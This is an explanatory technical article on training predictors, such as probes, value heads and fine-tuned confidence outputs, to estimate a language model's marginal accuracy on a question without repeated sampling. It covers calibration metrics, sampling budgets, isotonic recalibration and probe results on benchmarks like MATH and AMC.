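# Training language models to predict their own marginal accuracy without repeated sampling

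## What is a model's marginal accuracy, and why not measure it by sampling?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. This is called sampling, and it is why a model can answer the same question differently each time. Since about 2024, developers have trained many models to write out long working, called a reasoning trace, before giving a final answer. The trace also varies between attempts. One sample from such a model is a full run that produces a trace and an answer, and *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses samples of this kind in its experiments.

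Suppose a model gets a competition problem right in seven of ten attempts. Someone who asks only once can't tell whether the answer is right. Knowing the number 0.7 in advance would help them decide whether to send the question to a stronger model or a person. Such a number is called a confidence, and it is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right, so that 70% of answers with confidence 0.7 are correct.

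Seven out of ten is only an estimate. The quantity behind it is the share of right answers in an unlimited run of attempts, and this is the model's marginal accuracy on the question. Write x for the question, z for a trace, y for a final answer, and C(x, y) for correctness, which is 1 if y is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model first draws a trace given the question, then an answer given both, and marginal accuracy is the average of C over all of these draws:

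μ(x) = E[C(x, y)] = Σ_z p(z | x) · P(y is right | x, z)

A marginal probability is one averaged over some other variable, which here is the trace. *Program-Aided Reasoners (Better) Know What They Know* (Kabra, Rangreji et al., 2023) also treats the chain of reasoning as a hidden variable to average over, using ten sampled chains per question, but it counts how often the answers agree, not how often they are correct. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu et al., 2026) calls the same μ(x) "expected accuracy", and other work calls it "success probability".

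Marginal accuracy, μ, depends on the model and its sampling settings as well as the question. The main setting is temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. Yang and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA at temperatures of 1.0 and 0.25. Average accuracy hardly changed (65.1% against 65.7%), but the mean squared difference in estimated μ on individual questions was about 0.021, a typical shift of 0.14. A predictor of μ trained under one setting may therefore be somewhat wrong under another, even when the benchmark score barely changes.

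### Response correctness and the agreement rate

One quantity that is easily mistaken for μ(x) is response correctness, which is whether the answer at the end of a particular trace is right. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by the information available to the predictor. A pre-answer confidence depends on the question alone and should estimate μ(x). A post-answer confidence can also draw on the trace and the answer, and should estimate whether that answer is right.

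The two are linked. Say that on some question 60% of the model's traces take an approach that ends in a right answer 95% of the time, and the other 40% take one that ends in a right answer 20% of the time. A reader who can tell the approaches apart, but cannot check the result, should report 0.95 for the first and 0.2 for the second. Averaged over traces, these reports come to 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.65, which is μ(x). This is the law of total expectation:

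E[P(right | x, z, y)] = P(right | x) = μ(x)

The identity holds regardless of how much information the reader has. A perfect checker would report 1 on 65% of attempts and 0 on the rest, so the average would still be 0.65. But the identity requires the post-answer confidences to be right for this particular question. Calibration over a large set of questions doesn't guarantee that, because reports that are too high on one question can offset reports that are too low on another.

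*The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tracked how the probability of success changes over a trace. It cut traces at various points, had the model finish each fragment many times, and recorded how often the completions were right. For an empty fragment, the probability of success is exactly μ(x). As the trace continued, the probability often jumped at a key step or fell when the model went off on a tangent. For Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, the paper classed only 36% of the successful traces on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition as steadily rising. So a trace can contain a good deal of information about its outcome that was not available at the start.

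An ideal reasoner's confidence would not drift predictably as it reasons, because its first estimate should already include any change it could predict. Language models' expressed confidence does drift predictably. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) used a separate judge model to rate the belief expressed at the beginning and end of a model's reasoning on forecasting questions, contested opinions and academic paper reviews. The belief tended to move further in the direction it already leaned. These tasks are open-ended and some have no right answer, so the result may not carry over to exam questions. It is still a reason not to estimate μ by averaging a model's untrained expressions of confidence.

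The other quantity is the agreement rate, also known as self-consistency. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, define it for a given answer as the probability that an independent sample ends in an equivalent answer, and they note that it is not the probability that the answer is right. Where a question has exactly one right answer, μ(x) is the agreement rate of that answer, but identifying that answer requires the answer key. If a model gives 42 on seven attempts and 17 on three, the agreement rate of 42 is about 0.7 whether or not 42 is right, while μ is about 0.7 if the right answer is 42 and about 0.3 if it is 17.

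The gap between agreement and accuracy can be large in practice. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs with 50 samples per question on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of the cases, and in 48% of those the majority answer was wrong. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) found that agreement does track accuracy well for base models, which have had no training beyond text prediction, when they answer in a word or a sentence. Chain-of-thought reasoning broke the match, as did instruction-tuning with reinforcement learning, and reasoning models generally have both.

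### What it costs to sample

Suppose the answer key is available and someone simply counts. Each of k independent attempts succeeds with probability μ, so the share of successes is right on average and has a standard error of

√(μ(1 − μ) / k)

For μ = 0.7, the standard error is about 0.145 with 10 attempts and 0.046 with 100. Seven successes in ten attempts therefore do little to distinguish a success rate of 0.55 from one of 0.85. Halving the error takes four times as many attempts. Yang and colleagues give a formula for the worst case, μ = 0.5, by which a 95% margin of plus or minus 0.05 takes about 385 attempts on a single question. The standard error formula is also misleading near 0 and 1. After ten successes in ten attempts, it gives an estimated error of zero, though a model with μ = 0.9 would get that result about a third of the time.

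Yang and colleagues used 100 attempts per question, after checking that their comparisons of methods were mostly stable at that number. Bachmann and colleagues used 128, and report that reasoning models regularly generate 128,000 tokens on a difficult mathematics problem before they answer. At that length, estimating a model's accuracy on one question from 100 attempts takes 12.8 million tokens.

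Estimating a benchmark average takes far fewer samples than estimating μ for every question, which is perhaps why the number of samples needed per question gets less attention. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) splits the variance of a benchmark score into two parts, one due to the choice of questions and the other to randomness in the answers. Both shrink as the number of questions grows. One attempt at each of 1,000 questions estimates an average accuracy of 0.7 with a standard error of about 0.015. Estimating μ for each of those questions with a standard error of around 0.05 would take a hundred times as many attempts.

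Counting successes requires grading the attempts, and a new question from a user usually comes with no answer key. This is a more basic obstacle than the compute that sampling takes. Without an answer key, more samples give a better estimate of the agreement rate but don't directly measure μ. The training scheme in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) therefore uses the sampled success rate only as a training target, not at decision time.

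Researchers can instead do the sampling once, in advance. They take a set of questions with known answers, sample the model repeatedly on each, grade the attempts, and keep the success rates as labels. They then train a predictor to estimate the label from the question in a single pass. The predictor may be a probe (a small classifier or regression on the model's internal activations), an extra output head, or the model itself, trained to write the number as text. It is called an amortized predictor because it spreads the large initial computation over all later uses. For the mathematics benchmark MATH, Yang and colleagues had 12,000 training questions, which at 100 attempts each makes 1.2 million graded responses. A system that instead sampled ten times for every incoming question would generate as many responses after 120,000 questions, and the total would keep growing with each new question.

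A predictor that is trained once estimates μ for a new question by generalising from other questions. Its error depends on how well the question's features indicate its difficulty for this model, and on whether new questions resemble the old ones. Repeated sampling avoids both problems, because the fraction of successes has a known error and converges on μ as the number of samples grows.

### Scoring a confidence

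Researchers mostly compare predictors using three scores, each of which needs only a confidence and a judgment of right or wrong for every answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that most benchmarks already supply what these scores need, yet they found no calibration figures in the public reports for nine recent model releases.

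Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. If ten answers have confidence 0.9 and seven are right, while ten others have confidence 0.6 and six are right, the gaps are 0.2 and 0, and ECE is 0.1. The result depends on where the analyst draws the boundaries between groups.

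The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and its target, so lower is better. A confidence of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the answer is right and 0.64 if it is wrong. If answers of this sort are right 80% of the time, the average score is 0.16, the lowest that any single confidence could get. A scoring rule is called proper if reporting the true probability gives the best average score, as it does here.

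AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Suppose two right answers have confidences 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.3. Three of the four possible pairs are in the correct order, so AUROC is 0.75. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving them all would hurt calibration but leave AUROC unchanged.

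A predictor can have zero ECE without telling easy questions from hard ones, a well-known flaw of the metric. If a model always solves half of the questions in a dataset and solves each of the others 40% of the time, its average accuracy is 0.7. A predictor that reports 0.7 for every question is then perfectly calibrated, because 70% of the answers given that confidence are right, but its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) gives a version with ten pictures, seven of them of cats, and a classifier that always answers "cat" with confidence 0.7. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that reporting the average accuracy for every case brings a classifier's ECE to zero while discarding everything specific to the individual case.

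### Capability calibration

Yang and colleagues distinguish response calibration, which scores a confidence against the correctness of one sampled answer, from capability calibration, which scores it against μ(x). Their main measure of capability calibration is the Brier score, with μ(x) replacing the 0 or 1 for the sampled answer's correctness.

A short calculation connects the two. Fix a confidence s for a question before the model attempts it, and write s − C = (s − μ) + (μ − C). Square both sides and average over attempts. The cross term contains the average of μ − C, which is zero, so what remains is

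E[(s − C)²] = (s − μ)² + μ(1 − μ)

The last term is the variance of correctness on that question. Averaging over questions and rearranging gives the paper's theorem, which states that the Brier error against μ equals the expected Brier error against single responses minus the average variance of correctness.

When μ = 0.7, the variance is 0.21. A forecast of 0.7 has a squared error of 0.3² on the 70% of attempts that succeed and 0.7² on the 30% that fail, so its average squared error is 0.21 against individual responses and zero against μ. A forecast of 0.9 has an average squared error of 0.25 against responses and 0.04 against μ. The difference is 0.21 in both cases. An ideal forecast of μ can therefore get a mediocre score against single answers just because the model's correctness on the question varies between attempts.

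The scores differ on the dataset from the last section, where the model always solves half the problems and solves each of the others 40% of the time. The variance of correctness, averaged over all the problems, is 0.12.

| Predictor's report | ECE | Brier against responses | Brier against μ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 on every question | 0 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 on the easy half, 0.1 on the hard half | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.86 |
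| μ(x) on every question | 0 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.86 |

The constant predictor ties with the perfect one on ECE and beats the crude sorter in the middle row, but the sorter beats the constant predictor on both Brier scores. Even a predictor that knows μ perfectly has an AUROC of 0.86 and a Brier score against responses of 0.12, because right and wrong answers to the same hard question have the same pre-answer confidence. These figures therefore don't indicate a fault in the predictor. Since μ is continuous, Yang and colleagues measure ranking with Spearman's correlation instead, which compares the order of the confidences with the order of the μ values.

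The table also shows that the framework's standard is stricter than the word "calibration" in its name suggests. Ordinary calibration requires only that, among questions with a report of s, the average μ is s, whereas Yang and colleagues define the ideal as s = μ(x) on every question. The constant predictor is calibrated in the ordinary sense, but its Brier error against μ is 0.09. That is the variance of μ across the dataset, which Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls data variance. A Brier error against μ can therefore come from reports that are off on average, reports that fail to distinguish between questions, or both, and the score alone does not show which.

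Changing the target from a single response's correctness to μ does not, in expectation, change the ranking of pre-answer predictors, because the variance term does not depend on s. The benefit is less noise. Yang and colleagues compared three ways of estimating confidence over 21 pairings of model and dataset, and simulated grading one response per question 100,000 times. In six pairings, scoring against single responses could put a different method first than scoring against μ did. For gpt-oss-20b this happened in 12.3% of trials on MATH, 6.0% on AIME, and fewer than 5% on each of the other five datasets. When one method is clearly better, grading one response per question is enough to identify it. Labels from 100 samples are also noisy, and at μ = 0.7 their sampling noise adds 0.0021 to the measured Brier error. This amount is the same for every method, and the paper shows how to subtract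 it.

The theorem does not cover confidence that depends on the answer. For such confidence, scoring against μ instead of against responses can change which predictor looks better. In the earlier question with two kinds of trace, μ is 0.65. Always reporting 0.65 scores 0.2275 against responses, the best possible without seeing the trace. A predictor that reads the trace and reports 0.95 or 0.2 according to the approach scores 0.0925, which is far better. Against μ, however, the same predictor scores 0.135, while always reporting 0.65 scores zero. The predictor that reads the trace is the better one for deciding whether to accept an existing answer. But deciding whether to attempt the question at all, or how many attempts to make, requires a number before there is any trace to read. Yang and colleagues test their framework on both of these uses.

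## How can a predictor learn a probability from noisy right-or-wrong labels?

Each graded attempt gives only a 1 or a 0, but predictors trained on these labels can still learn to output probabilities. Probes, output heads and fine-tuned models all rely on the same standard fact about averages to do this.

### Why labels of 0 and 1 can teach 0.7

Let h stand for whatever the predictor has to go on, such as the model's activations after reading the question, and let L be the label. Suppose that many training cases share the same h, so that the predictor must give them all the same number s. Under squared error, its average loss on these cases splits as it did for a single question, with the average label in place of μ:

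E[(s − L)² | h] = (s − E[L | h])² + Var(L | h)

Only the first term depends on s, and it is zero when s equals the average label. Log loss, or cross-entropy, is −log s when the label is 1 and −log(1 − s) when it is 0. If the average label is m, the average loss is −m log s − (1 − m) log(1 − s). Its slope is (s − m) / (s(1 − s)), which is zero only at s = m.

Under either loss, the best output is the conditional mean, which is the average label among cases with the same h. If h contains only information about the question, this is the average of μ over those questions. Labels from one attempt and success rates over ten attempts give the same target, because both equal μ on average, and they differ only in noise. If they come from the same ten attempts, the noise is the same too, because labelling a question 0.7 has the same effect on the fit as listing it ten times at a tenth of the weight,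 with seven labels of 1 and three of 0.

Absolute error, for example, lacks this property. If μ = 0.7, the average loss on single outcomes is 0.7(1 − s) + 0.3s, which is lowest at s = 1. A predictor trained with this loss would learn to output 1 for every question that the model gets right more than half the time.

Knowledge distillation is a close parallel. It trains a small "student" model on the probabilities that a larger "teacher" assigns to each possible label. *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) uses the law of total variance to explain why true class probabilities are better targets than hard labels: they reduce the variance of the training loss. A real teacher's probabilities may be wrong, however, and *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) describes the result as a trade-off between bias and variance. Success rates counted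 from graded attempts don't have this bias, so the only decision is how many attempts to run to reduce the noise.

### What the predictor converges to

The conditional mean averages μ over questions that look alike to the predictor, so it can differ from μ for any one question. In the earlier dataset, where the model always solves half of the questions and solves each of the others 40% of the time, a probe that cannot tell the two halves apart converges to 0.7 on every question, and more labels of the same kind won't help. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) call this error grouping loss in *Beyond calibration*. They found it in modern neural networks for images and text, notably when the test data differed from the training data.

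For a predictor that sees only the question, the expected squared error against a single outcome splits into three parts:

E[(s − C)²] = E[(s − E[μ | h])²] + E[Var(μ | h)] + E[μ(1 − μ)]

More training data can shrink the first part. The second, σ², is the variance of μ among questions that look alike, and reducing it requires a more informative input. The third, ν, is the average variance of correctness, which drops out when the predictor is scored against μ. If σ² = 0.04 and ν = 0.15, the best possible predictor with this input has a Brier score of 0.19 against single responses and 0.04 against μ.

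Even with unlimited data, a linear probe may not reach the conditional mean, because it can only output a weighted sum of its inputs, perhaps passed through a fixed curve. This limit may not matter much in practice, because Yang and colleagues found that small two-layer networks did no better than linear probes.

### The training recipe

Most of the methods follow the same steps.

1. Choose questions like those the predictor will meet in use. Yang and colleagues had as few as 348 to train on, for the science benchmark GPQA. Some questions have to be set aside for recalibration and testing, and all attempts at a question should stay on the same side of the split.
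2. Sample the model with the settings it will have in use. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, drew 50 attempts per question from small models but only 5 from gpt-oss-20b, because of the expense. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, drew 20 for each of about 568,000 questions, which comes to over 11 million responses per model.
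3. Grade the answers against a key. Without a key, one can compare the answers with each other, but the target is then the agreement rate.
4. Choose the input. From the question alone, the predictor learns an average of μ. If the input also includes a response, the label should be the correctness of that same response, and the predictor learns post-answer confidence.
5. Fit the predictor with squared error or log loss. Lugoloobi and colleagues used squared error for success rates and log loss for single outcomes, though either loss suits either label. Yang and colleagues tried both on validation data and settled on log loss for all three of their models.
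6. Recalibrate the scores on questions that played no part in the fit.
7. In use, compute the input once, run the predictor and apply the recalibration. For a probe on the question alone, Yang and colleagues put the cost below that of generating a single token.

### How many attempts per question?

Suppose that a researcher can afford B generations and that new questions are free. They can make k attempts at each of B/k questions. Take a group of questions that look alike to the predictor, and suppose for simplicity that the whole budget goes to this group. The success rate on one question differs from the group's average μ for two reasons. The question's own μ is different, which contributes a variance of σ², and k attempts measure that μ imperfectly, which contributes ν/k. Averaging over B/k independent questions gives

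variance of the estimated mean = (σ² + ν/k) / (B/k) = (kσ² + ν) / B

The sampling noise contributes ν/B however the attempts are divided among questions. Repeating questions only increases the other term, because it leaves fewer distinct questions. With σ² = 0.04, ν = 0.15 and B = 1,000, the results are:

| Attempts per question (k) | Questions | Variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.00019 | 0.014 |
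| 2 | 500 | 0.00023 | 0.015 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.00055 | 0.023 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.00415 | 0.064 |

Ten attempts at each of 100 questions are worth about as much as single attempts at 345 different questions, so nearly two thirds of the attempts are wasted. In this model, using a fixed number of attempts on different questions is always better than repeating questions, unless σ² is zero, when the two are equally good. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives a similar example for benchmark averages. If μ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, a second attempt at every question cuts the variance of the average by a third, while using those extra attempts on new questions would cut it by half.

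Earlier work on human annotation reached a similar conclusion. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) showed that with a fixed labelling budget and unlimited examples, labelling many examples once is better than labelling fewer examples several times, provided the annotators are good enough.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that new questions are free. If each question, with its answer key, instead uses as much of the budget as c attempts, the variance becomes (σ² + ν/k)(c + k)/B, and the best k is √(cν/σ²). With the same σ² and ν, that is about 6 attempts when c = 10 and 19 when c = 100. This applies when an expert writes the answer key, because a program can then check further attempts against it almost for free. If the expert has to read every attempt, each attempt becomes more expensive instead, and repetition is less attractive.

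*Quantity vs Quality* (2022) found that taking a majority vote over several labels for each image sped up training, with similar or better peak performance, in experiments on handwritten digits with artificial label noise. It also argued for repeated labels because checking a label is much quicker than putting a new example through the network. Voting suits a task where each image has one true label and the variation is error, but a predictor of μ has to learn the variation itself. If μ = 0.7, a majority of five attempts will succeed 84% of the time, so a predictor trained on the majority outcome would learn 0.84. Training on the average of the attempts avoids this.

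The supply of questions may also be limited. With n questions and k attempts at each, the variance is (σ² + ν/k)/n, which falls as k rises but never below σ²/n. For 348 questions and the same σ² and ν, the variance is 0.00055 with one attempt per question, 0.00016 with ten and 0.00012 with a hundred, so the first ten attempts help much more than the next ninety.

Zollo and colleagues offer some evidence on this from a predictor of agreement between answers, to which the same argument applies. With the number of questions fixed, increasing the responses per training question from two to five raised the average AUROC from 0.685 to 0.708 but hardly changed ECE.

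None of this helps someone who needs to know μ for a particular question. *REIN* (2026), a method for training models to reflect and abstain, classifies a question as beyond the model's ability if all 16 attempts fail. But a model with μ = 0.17 would fail all 16 about 5% of the time. Ruling out a μ above 0.05 with the same confidence takes about 60 straight failures, and as *REIN* notes, the work of generating and checking answers grows roughly in proportion to the number of attempts.

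### Isotonic regression and held-out data

A fitted predictor may rank questions sensibly but still give probabilities that are too high or too extreme. Recalibration addresses this by learning a function from the raw score to a probability. One common method, Platt scaling, fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters, and Lugoloobi and colleagues apply it to their right-or-wrong probes. Isotonic regression assumes less about the curve's shape, requiring only that a higher score never gets a lower probability. Among the functions that meet this requirement, it picks the one closest to the observed outcomes in squared error.

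The usual algorithm sorts the held-out cases by score and starts with each outcome as its own block. Whenever a block has a higher average than the one after it, the algorithm merges the two. Suppose eight cases, in order of score, have outcomes 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The second, third and fourth merge into a block with average 1/3, and the fifth and sixth into one with average 1/2. The fitted probabilities are then 0 for the first case, 1/3 for the next three, 1/2 for the next two and 1 for the last two. A new case can take the value of the held-out case with the nearest score. With hundreds of cases, the blocks are larger and their averages are more reliable estimates of the conditional mean of the outcome given only the score.

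The outcomes used for recalibration have to come from questions that the predictor did not train on. A linear probe on Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, one of the models that Yang and colleagues studied, has 4,096 inputs, while their GPQA training set has 348 questions. Without constraints on its weights, such a probe could fit nearly any set of training labels exactly, including the noise. Its scores on those questions would look perfect, leaving isotonic regression nothing to correct. Across 36 pairings of model and dataset, Zollo and colleagues found that learning a score from 200 questions and recalibrating it on another 200 gave about half the ECE of learning the score from all 400. If a score needs no training, as with the model's own token probabilities, every labelled question can be used for recalibration.

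Isotonic regression also has a theoretical guarantee. In *An analysis of binary isotonic regression*, Rossellini, Barber and colleagues (2026) proved that with 0/1 outcomes its calibration error on new cases shrinks towards zero at a rate of at most about n^(−1/6), up to a logarithmic factor, where n is the number of held-out cases. The new cases must come from the same distribution, but the theorem holds however poor the score is and needs only one graded attempt per held-out question. The proof uses the fact that n binary outcomes can produce at most about 0.88 × n^(2/3) distinct fitted values, or roughly 88 for 1,000 cases, so the blocks can't all be tiny. Halving the bound takes at least 64 times as much data, and Zollo and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is not tight at the sizes they used.

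Recalibration cannot reverse the order of two scores or separate questions that share one. Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B whether it could answer each question in SimpleQA, a hard factual benchmark, and took the probability of "Yes" as its confidence. Isotonic regression reduced the Brier error against μ from 0.601 to 0.028. Most of this gain probably came from lowering the scores towards the model's average accuracy, which was 3.1%. Reporting 0.031 for every question would have given an error of at most 0.030.

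### When labels go stale

A label describes the model that made the attempts, with its settings at the time. If μ later changes, the predictor still outputs the old average.

Changing the temperature is the mildest case. Yang and colleagues found that lowering it from 0.6 to 0.3 for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA barely changed how the questions ranked by μ (Spearman correlation 0.97). For gpt-oss-20b on the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, the correlation between the rankings at temperatures 1.0 and 0.5 was only 0.67, even though μ itself changed little. Most of those questions have a μ near 1, so small shifts and sampling noise are enough to reorder them.

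On TriviaQA, the Brier error of the Olmo probe was 0.110 at temperature 0.6 and 0.132 at 0.15. Some of that increase may come from the lower temperature itself rather than from stale labels. A lower temperature makes attempts at the same question more alike, which pushes μ towards 0 or 1 and leaves more variation between questions to predict. Wang saw this shift when comparing pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Sampling noise was the larger component at temperature 0.8 and variation between questions was larger at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. Repeated attempts are therefore an even worse use of a budget at low temperature.

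Changing the reasoning budget can matter more. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that moving gpt-oss-20b from low to high reasoning effort raised its accuracy on mathematics, measured by majority vote over five attempts, from 86.6% to 92.0%. Labels collected at low effort would therefore underestimate accuracy at high effort, probably by different amounts on different questions.

Further training changes the model's weights, which changes both μ and the activations that a probe uses as input. *Where Groups Split* (2026) estimates pass rates from four attempts per question, before and after a short trial run of reinforcement learning, and uses them to decide which questions to train on. It doesn't update these estimates as the main run changes the model. Outdated estimates may be tolerable when they only waste some training compute, but they are riskier when someone uses them to decide whether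 to trust an answer.

Training a model to report its own confidence can cause the same problem, because the update may change how often the model answers correctly. Ni and colleagues avoid this by freezing the original weights and training only small added matrices and an output head. The original model can still answer questions, and the labels still apply to it.

Checking whether the predictor is stale takes little data, because it requires only averages. With one graded attempt at each of 400 fresh questions and an accuracy near 0.7, the average has a standard error of about 0.023, which is small enough to detect a shift of five points or more in most cases. Isotonic regression on the same outcomes can then correct the overall level. If the ranking of questions by accuracy has also changed, the predictor needs to be refit on new labels.

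## Can activations reveal how often the model will succeed before it answers?

A predictor given only the question can at best output the average of μ over questions it cannot distinguish, so the choice of input matters a great deal. The model's activations are a natural input because the model computes them anyway to answer, and they may hold information about the model's knowledge as well as the question's content.

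### P(IK), an early trained predictor

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. The training labels recorded whether the model's answers, sampled at temperature 1, were correct, so P(IK) estimates μ before the model answers.

The researchers added a value head to the model, an extra output that turns activations into a single number and plays no part in choosing the next token. The head gives a number at every token, but the researchers used only the one at the last token of the input, both to compute the training loss and to read P(IK) when testing. They also tried having the model write its confidence as a percentage in steps of ten, but early experiments showed no major gains and they continued with the head.

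The head predicted success well on questions like those it had trained on, but it was less well calibrated on new tasks. P(IK) also rose when the prompt included a relevant document or a hint for solving a mathematics problem, so it depended on the context as well as the question. The paper describes P(IK) as "fundamentally a question about the model itself", because different models know the answers to different questions. Later experiments have tested that description, mostly with open-weight models and with probes that leave the model unchanged.

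### Fitting a linear probe

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. After each layer, it has a list of numbers for each token, called activations, and the list typically contains a few thousand numbers. A token's activations can reflect all of the text before it, so those at the end of the prompt can reflect the whole question. Chat software also adds fixed markers after the question, the last of which opens the model's turn, and a probe can use the activations at those markers too.

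Call one such list h. A linear probe multiplies each number in h by a learned weight and adds up the results, which gives the score w·h. For success rates p, Lugoloobi and colleagues fit the weights by ridge regression, which minimises

Σ (w·h − p)² + α‖w‖²

where the sum runs over the training questions and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The second term is the regularisation, which discourages large weights and so limits how closely the probe can fit noise. For right-or-wrong labels they pass the score through an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^(−w·h)), and minimise log loss with the same kind of penalty. Ridge regression can output numbers below 0 or above 1, so its scores are best treated as a ranking until someone recalibrates them.

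To choose the layer, token and α, Lugoloobi and colleagues fitted a separate probe for every layer and marker position at each of eight values of α from 0.001 to 10,000, then kept the combination that did best on a validation set. Picking the best of hundreds of probes inflates the validation score. On the MATH benchmark, the selected probe for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, had an AUROC of 0.891 on the validation questions and 0.846 on the test questions.

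The choice of layer may matter less than this search suggests. Yang and colleagues averaged the last token's activations over all layers, which did better on their validation sets than any single layer. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) compared the last eight layers of a 36-layer model and found cross-validated AUROCs between 0.873 and 0.878. But *No Answer Needed* (Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) found that early layers generally did poorly and that performance levelled off around the middle of the network.

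Cencerrado and colleagues also used a simpler probe with no weights to optimise. They averaged the activations for questions the model got right and subtracted the average for those it got wrong, which gave them a direction. A new question's score is the position of its activations along that direction. As few as 160 trivia questions gave robust results, and 2,560 worked as well as the full set of 48,540. The score is not a probability, so it has to be recalibrated before it can be used to estimate μ.

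### Mathematics, and the effect of longer reasoning

Lugoloobi and colleagues applied their probes to nine model configurations. Three were gpt-oss-20b at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The others were DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, and five Qwen2.5 models, including two specialised in mathematics and two in code. They estimated success rates from 50 attempts per question for the small models and five for gpt-oss-20b.

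The main test of success rates used about 4,000 problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), taken by secondary school students. The probes trained on 640 of these, with 160 for validation and 2,975 for testing. The rank correlation between the probe's score and the measured success rate was 0.64 for both mathematics models. For gpt-oss-20b it was 0.58 at low effort, 0.50 at medium and 0.40 at high. A separate set of probes predicted whether the majority vote over five attempts would be right. Averaged over MATH, GSM8K and the 2025 AIME competition, their AUROC for gpt-oss-20b was 0.78 at low effort, 0.70 at medium and 0.64 at high.

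Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning changes how the model represents difficulty, making the model's chance of success harder to extract with a linear probe. This is plausible, since a longer trace leaves more room for events that nobody could predict from the question. But the labels also changed as effort rose, and two simple baselines that don't use the model's activations can help check whether that explains the result. One uses only the number of words in the question. The other, TF-IDF, counts the words and gives more weight to those that are rare in the dataset.

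| gpt-oss-20b | Low effort | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC accuracy (majority of five) | 60% | 78% | 84% |
| AMC rank correlation, probe | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| AMC rank correlation, TF-IDF | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| AMC rank correlation, word count | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| AMC AUROC, probe | 0.793 | 0.735 | 0.691 |
| AMC AUROC, TF-IDF | 0.692 | 0.649 | 0.625 |
| MATH AUROC, probe | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.855 |
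| GSM8K AUROC, probe | 0.767 | 0.660 | 0.680 |
| AIME 2025 AUROC, probe | 0.731 | 0.600 | 0.375 |

The probe's rank correlation fell by 31% between low and high effort, while the correlations for the TF-IDF and word-count baselines fell by 40% and 37%. The baselines don't use the model's activations, so a change in activations can't explain their decline. Something about the success rates themselves must have made them harder to predict.

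One likely reason is that the success rates bunched together near 1. Suppose, to take an extreme case, that the model always solves a share p of the questions and never solves the rest. A predictor with AUROC A then has a rank correlation of

(2A − 1) × √(3p(1 − p))

If p rises from 0.60 to 0.84, the square root falls from 0.85 to 0.63. For a probe that tells solved from unsolved questions equally well, the correlation would drop from 0.58 to about 0.43, most of the way to the 0.40 that Lugoloobi and colleagues measured. This is only a rough guide, because real success rates are less extreme. Noise adds to the problem, because on a question with μ = 0.9, the model gets all five attempts right 59% of the time.

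AUROC does not depend on the share of right answers in this way, but about four fifths of the fall in average AUROC, from 0.78 to 0.64, comes from AIME 2025, which has only 30 questions. At high effort the model got 28 right and two wrong, so the AUROC is computed from 56 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The probe put 21 of these pairs in the right order, which gives an AUROC of 0.375. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, with a standard error of about 0.21, so 0.375 is well within chance. On MATH, which has 5,000 test questions, the AUROC did not fall.

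Lugoloobi and colleagues report that a small neural network partly recovers the signal that the linear probe loses at high effort, with an average AUROC of 0.76 against 0.64, and they suggest that the information remains in a nonlinear form. The higher average comes from AIME 2025, where the network correctly ordered 48 of the 56 pairs of right and wrong answers, but every pair includes one of the same two wrong answers. On MATH and GSM8K, the network did worse than the linear probe (0.823 against 0.855, and 0.610 against 0.680).

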